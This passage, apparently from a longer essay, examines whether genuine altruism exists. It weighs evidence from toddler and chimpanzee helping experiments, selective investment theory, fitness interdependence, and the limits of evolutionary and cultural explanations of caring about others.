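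Treating innate desires as purer than learned ones also raises a difficulty. The mother's desire for her daughter's recovery exists because ancestors with similar desires left more descendants. If a history of benefit taints the medic's concern, it is hard to see why it wouldn't taint hers. Piccinini and Schulz can answer that her disposition evolved partly because it helped someone else to reproduce, while the capacity to learn from rewards evolved only because it helped the learner. This biological difference is real but has no obvious bearing on whether the medic cares about the wounded man.

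The origin of a desire can still be evidence of what it is for. If the medic lost all interest in his comrades on the day the praise stopped, we might suspect that he had wanted praise all along. The suspicion could be unfair, because people also stop caring about friends they once truly cared about. Piccinini and Schulz predict that desires to help learned through reward will often last after the encouragement ends, which researchers could test. From this they draw the hopeful conclusion that schools might teach children not to want to bully, instead of only teaching them not to do it.

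### Toddlers and chimpanzees

In Warneken and Tomasello's experiments, 18-month-olds crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that they did so without any reward, when their parents weren't there, and even when they had to leave a new toy or get past obstacles. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that rewarding toddlers for helping makes them less helpful. This is strong evidence that toddlers don't help in order to get a reward.

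In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), 19-month-old children repeatedly handed appealing food to a stranger, and the experimenters also tested hungry children. A hungry child who gives food away gives up something she wants.

Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found that chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda also help others. In the first experiment, a person the chimpanzees barely knew tried and failed to reach a stick through some bars. The chimpanzees handed it over about as often as 18-month-old children did, whether or not they got a reward. They kept helping in a second experiment, where it took more effort. In a third, they used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee get food.

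Other studies suggest that chimpanzees are more selective than this. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) put pairs of chimpanzees in adjacent booths and gave each the tool the other needed, so that one had a straw but needed a stick. Requests played an important part in the help they saw. A chimpanzee that hands over a stick when its neighbour begs may want the neighbour to have it or the begging to stop. Barragan and colleagues add that chimpanzees are notably reluctant to hand over food.

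None of these studies excludes selfish motives as carefully as Batson's do. According to the encyclopedia, adults may have rewarded the toddlers for helping in the past, or the toddlers may have wanted approval. The second is less likely, because children seem to start managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only later. A toddler might also enjoy joining in, or want the peg back where it belongs. So the studies make it hard to believe that people help only after learning that helping benefits them, but they don't show that a child who picks up a peg is concerned for the adult's well-being.

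### Bonds that override self-interest

The psychologist Stephanie Brown studied under Robert Cialdini, one of Batson's main critics. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Evidence of Altruism in Turbulent Times*, much of her early work aimed to show that altruistic motives don't exist, until the evidence changed her mind. With her father, she developed **selective investment theory**, the idea that strong social bonds evolved to make people help each other even when it requires great sacrifice. She says bonds "get us to suppress our self-interest when necessary". Brown thus thinks selfless help is made possible by the same closeness that led Cialdini to doubt that help is selfless.

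In *Does Altruism Exist?* (2026), a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, Brown, Brown and Cavallino use what they call fitness interdependence to explain how selection could favour altruistic motives. When two individuals' chances of reproducing depend on each other, as when parents raise a child together, each benefits in evolutionary terms from the other's success. Brown and colleagues also cite animal research that traces parental care to a region of the hypothalamus, and argue that bonds between adults depend on dopamine and oxytocin. The Association for Psychological Science summarises their case in *Do You Believe in Altruism?*

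Fitness interdependence explains why selection would favour costly help, but it doesn't show what the helpers want. If a father's reproductive success depends on his partner's survival, selection would favour fathers who look after their partners, whether they do so because they care about them or because they find their suffering unbearable. Brain research is more relevant to motives. Scientists have found that the brain suppresses reward motivation when people help those they are bonded to, which is some evidence against the idea that they help for pleasure. But the bond also interrupts the stress response, so a hedonist could say that they help to relieve their own stress.

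### How far evolutionary arguments reach

Selection acts on a desire through the behaviour it produces and the resources it uses. Evolutionary reasoning can therefore favour one motive over another only if the two would have led our ancestors to act differently or would have used different amounts of resources. Stich's hedonistic parent acts just like an altruistic one, so an argument from reliability can't rule her out. An argument from resource use might, but nobody knows how many resources an extra step of reasoning took from our ancestors.

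Evolution does undermine the idea that we should assume egoism until someone shows otherwise. Piccinini and Schulz note that the cells of a body help one another, and that many insects do so through automatic responses, without any desires. Such mechanisms almost certainly came before desires. If helping has a default explanation, it should be these mechanisms rather than a hidden calculation of self-interest.

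Evolution may also explain only part of why people are altruistic. Stich notes that Batson's participants were all Americans and nearly all students, and that people from rich Western countries are often unusual in psychological studies. Altruistic motives might be common in some cultures and rare in others, as a taste for very spicy food is. He builds on a proposal by Chandra Sripada that selection gave people a mechanism for learning local norms, because sharing norms helps a group coordinate. If people learn to care about others from such norms, evolution explains why they can learn norms, but the history of their community explains why those norms require helping.

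Abigail Marsh, whose team studied people who give a kidney to a stranger, thinks that people in every society care about others but express it differently. She and her colleagues compared seven kinds of help, including giving blood and volunteering, across 152 countries, and found that countries with more of one kind tended to have more of the others. But they measured only what people do, so their results can't show whether the motives are the same everywhere.

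Even if Sober and Wilson are right about parents, their argument doesn't explain why a volunteer would want two strangers to learn to read, because it accounts only for a mother's desire that her own children do well.
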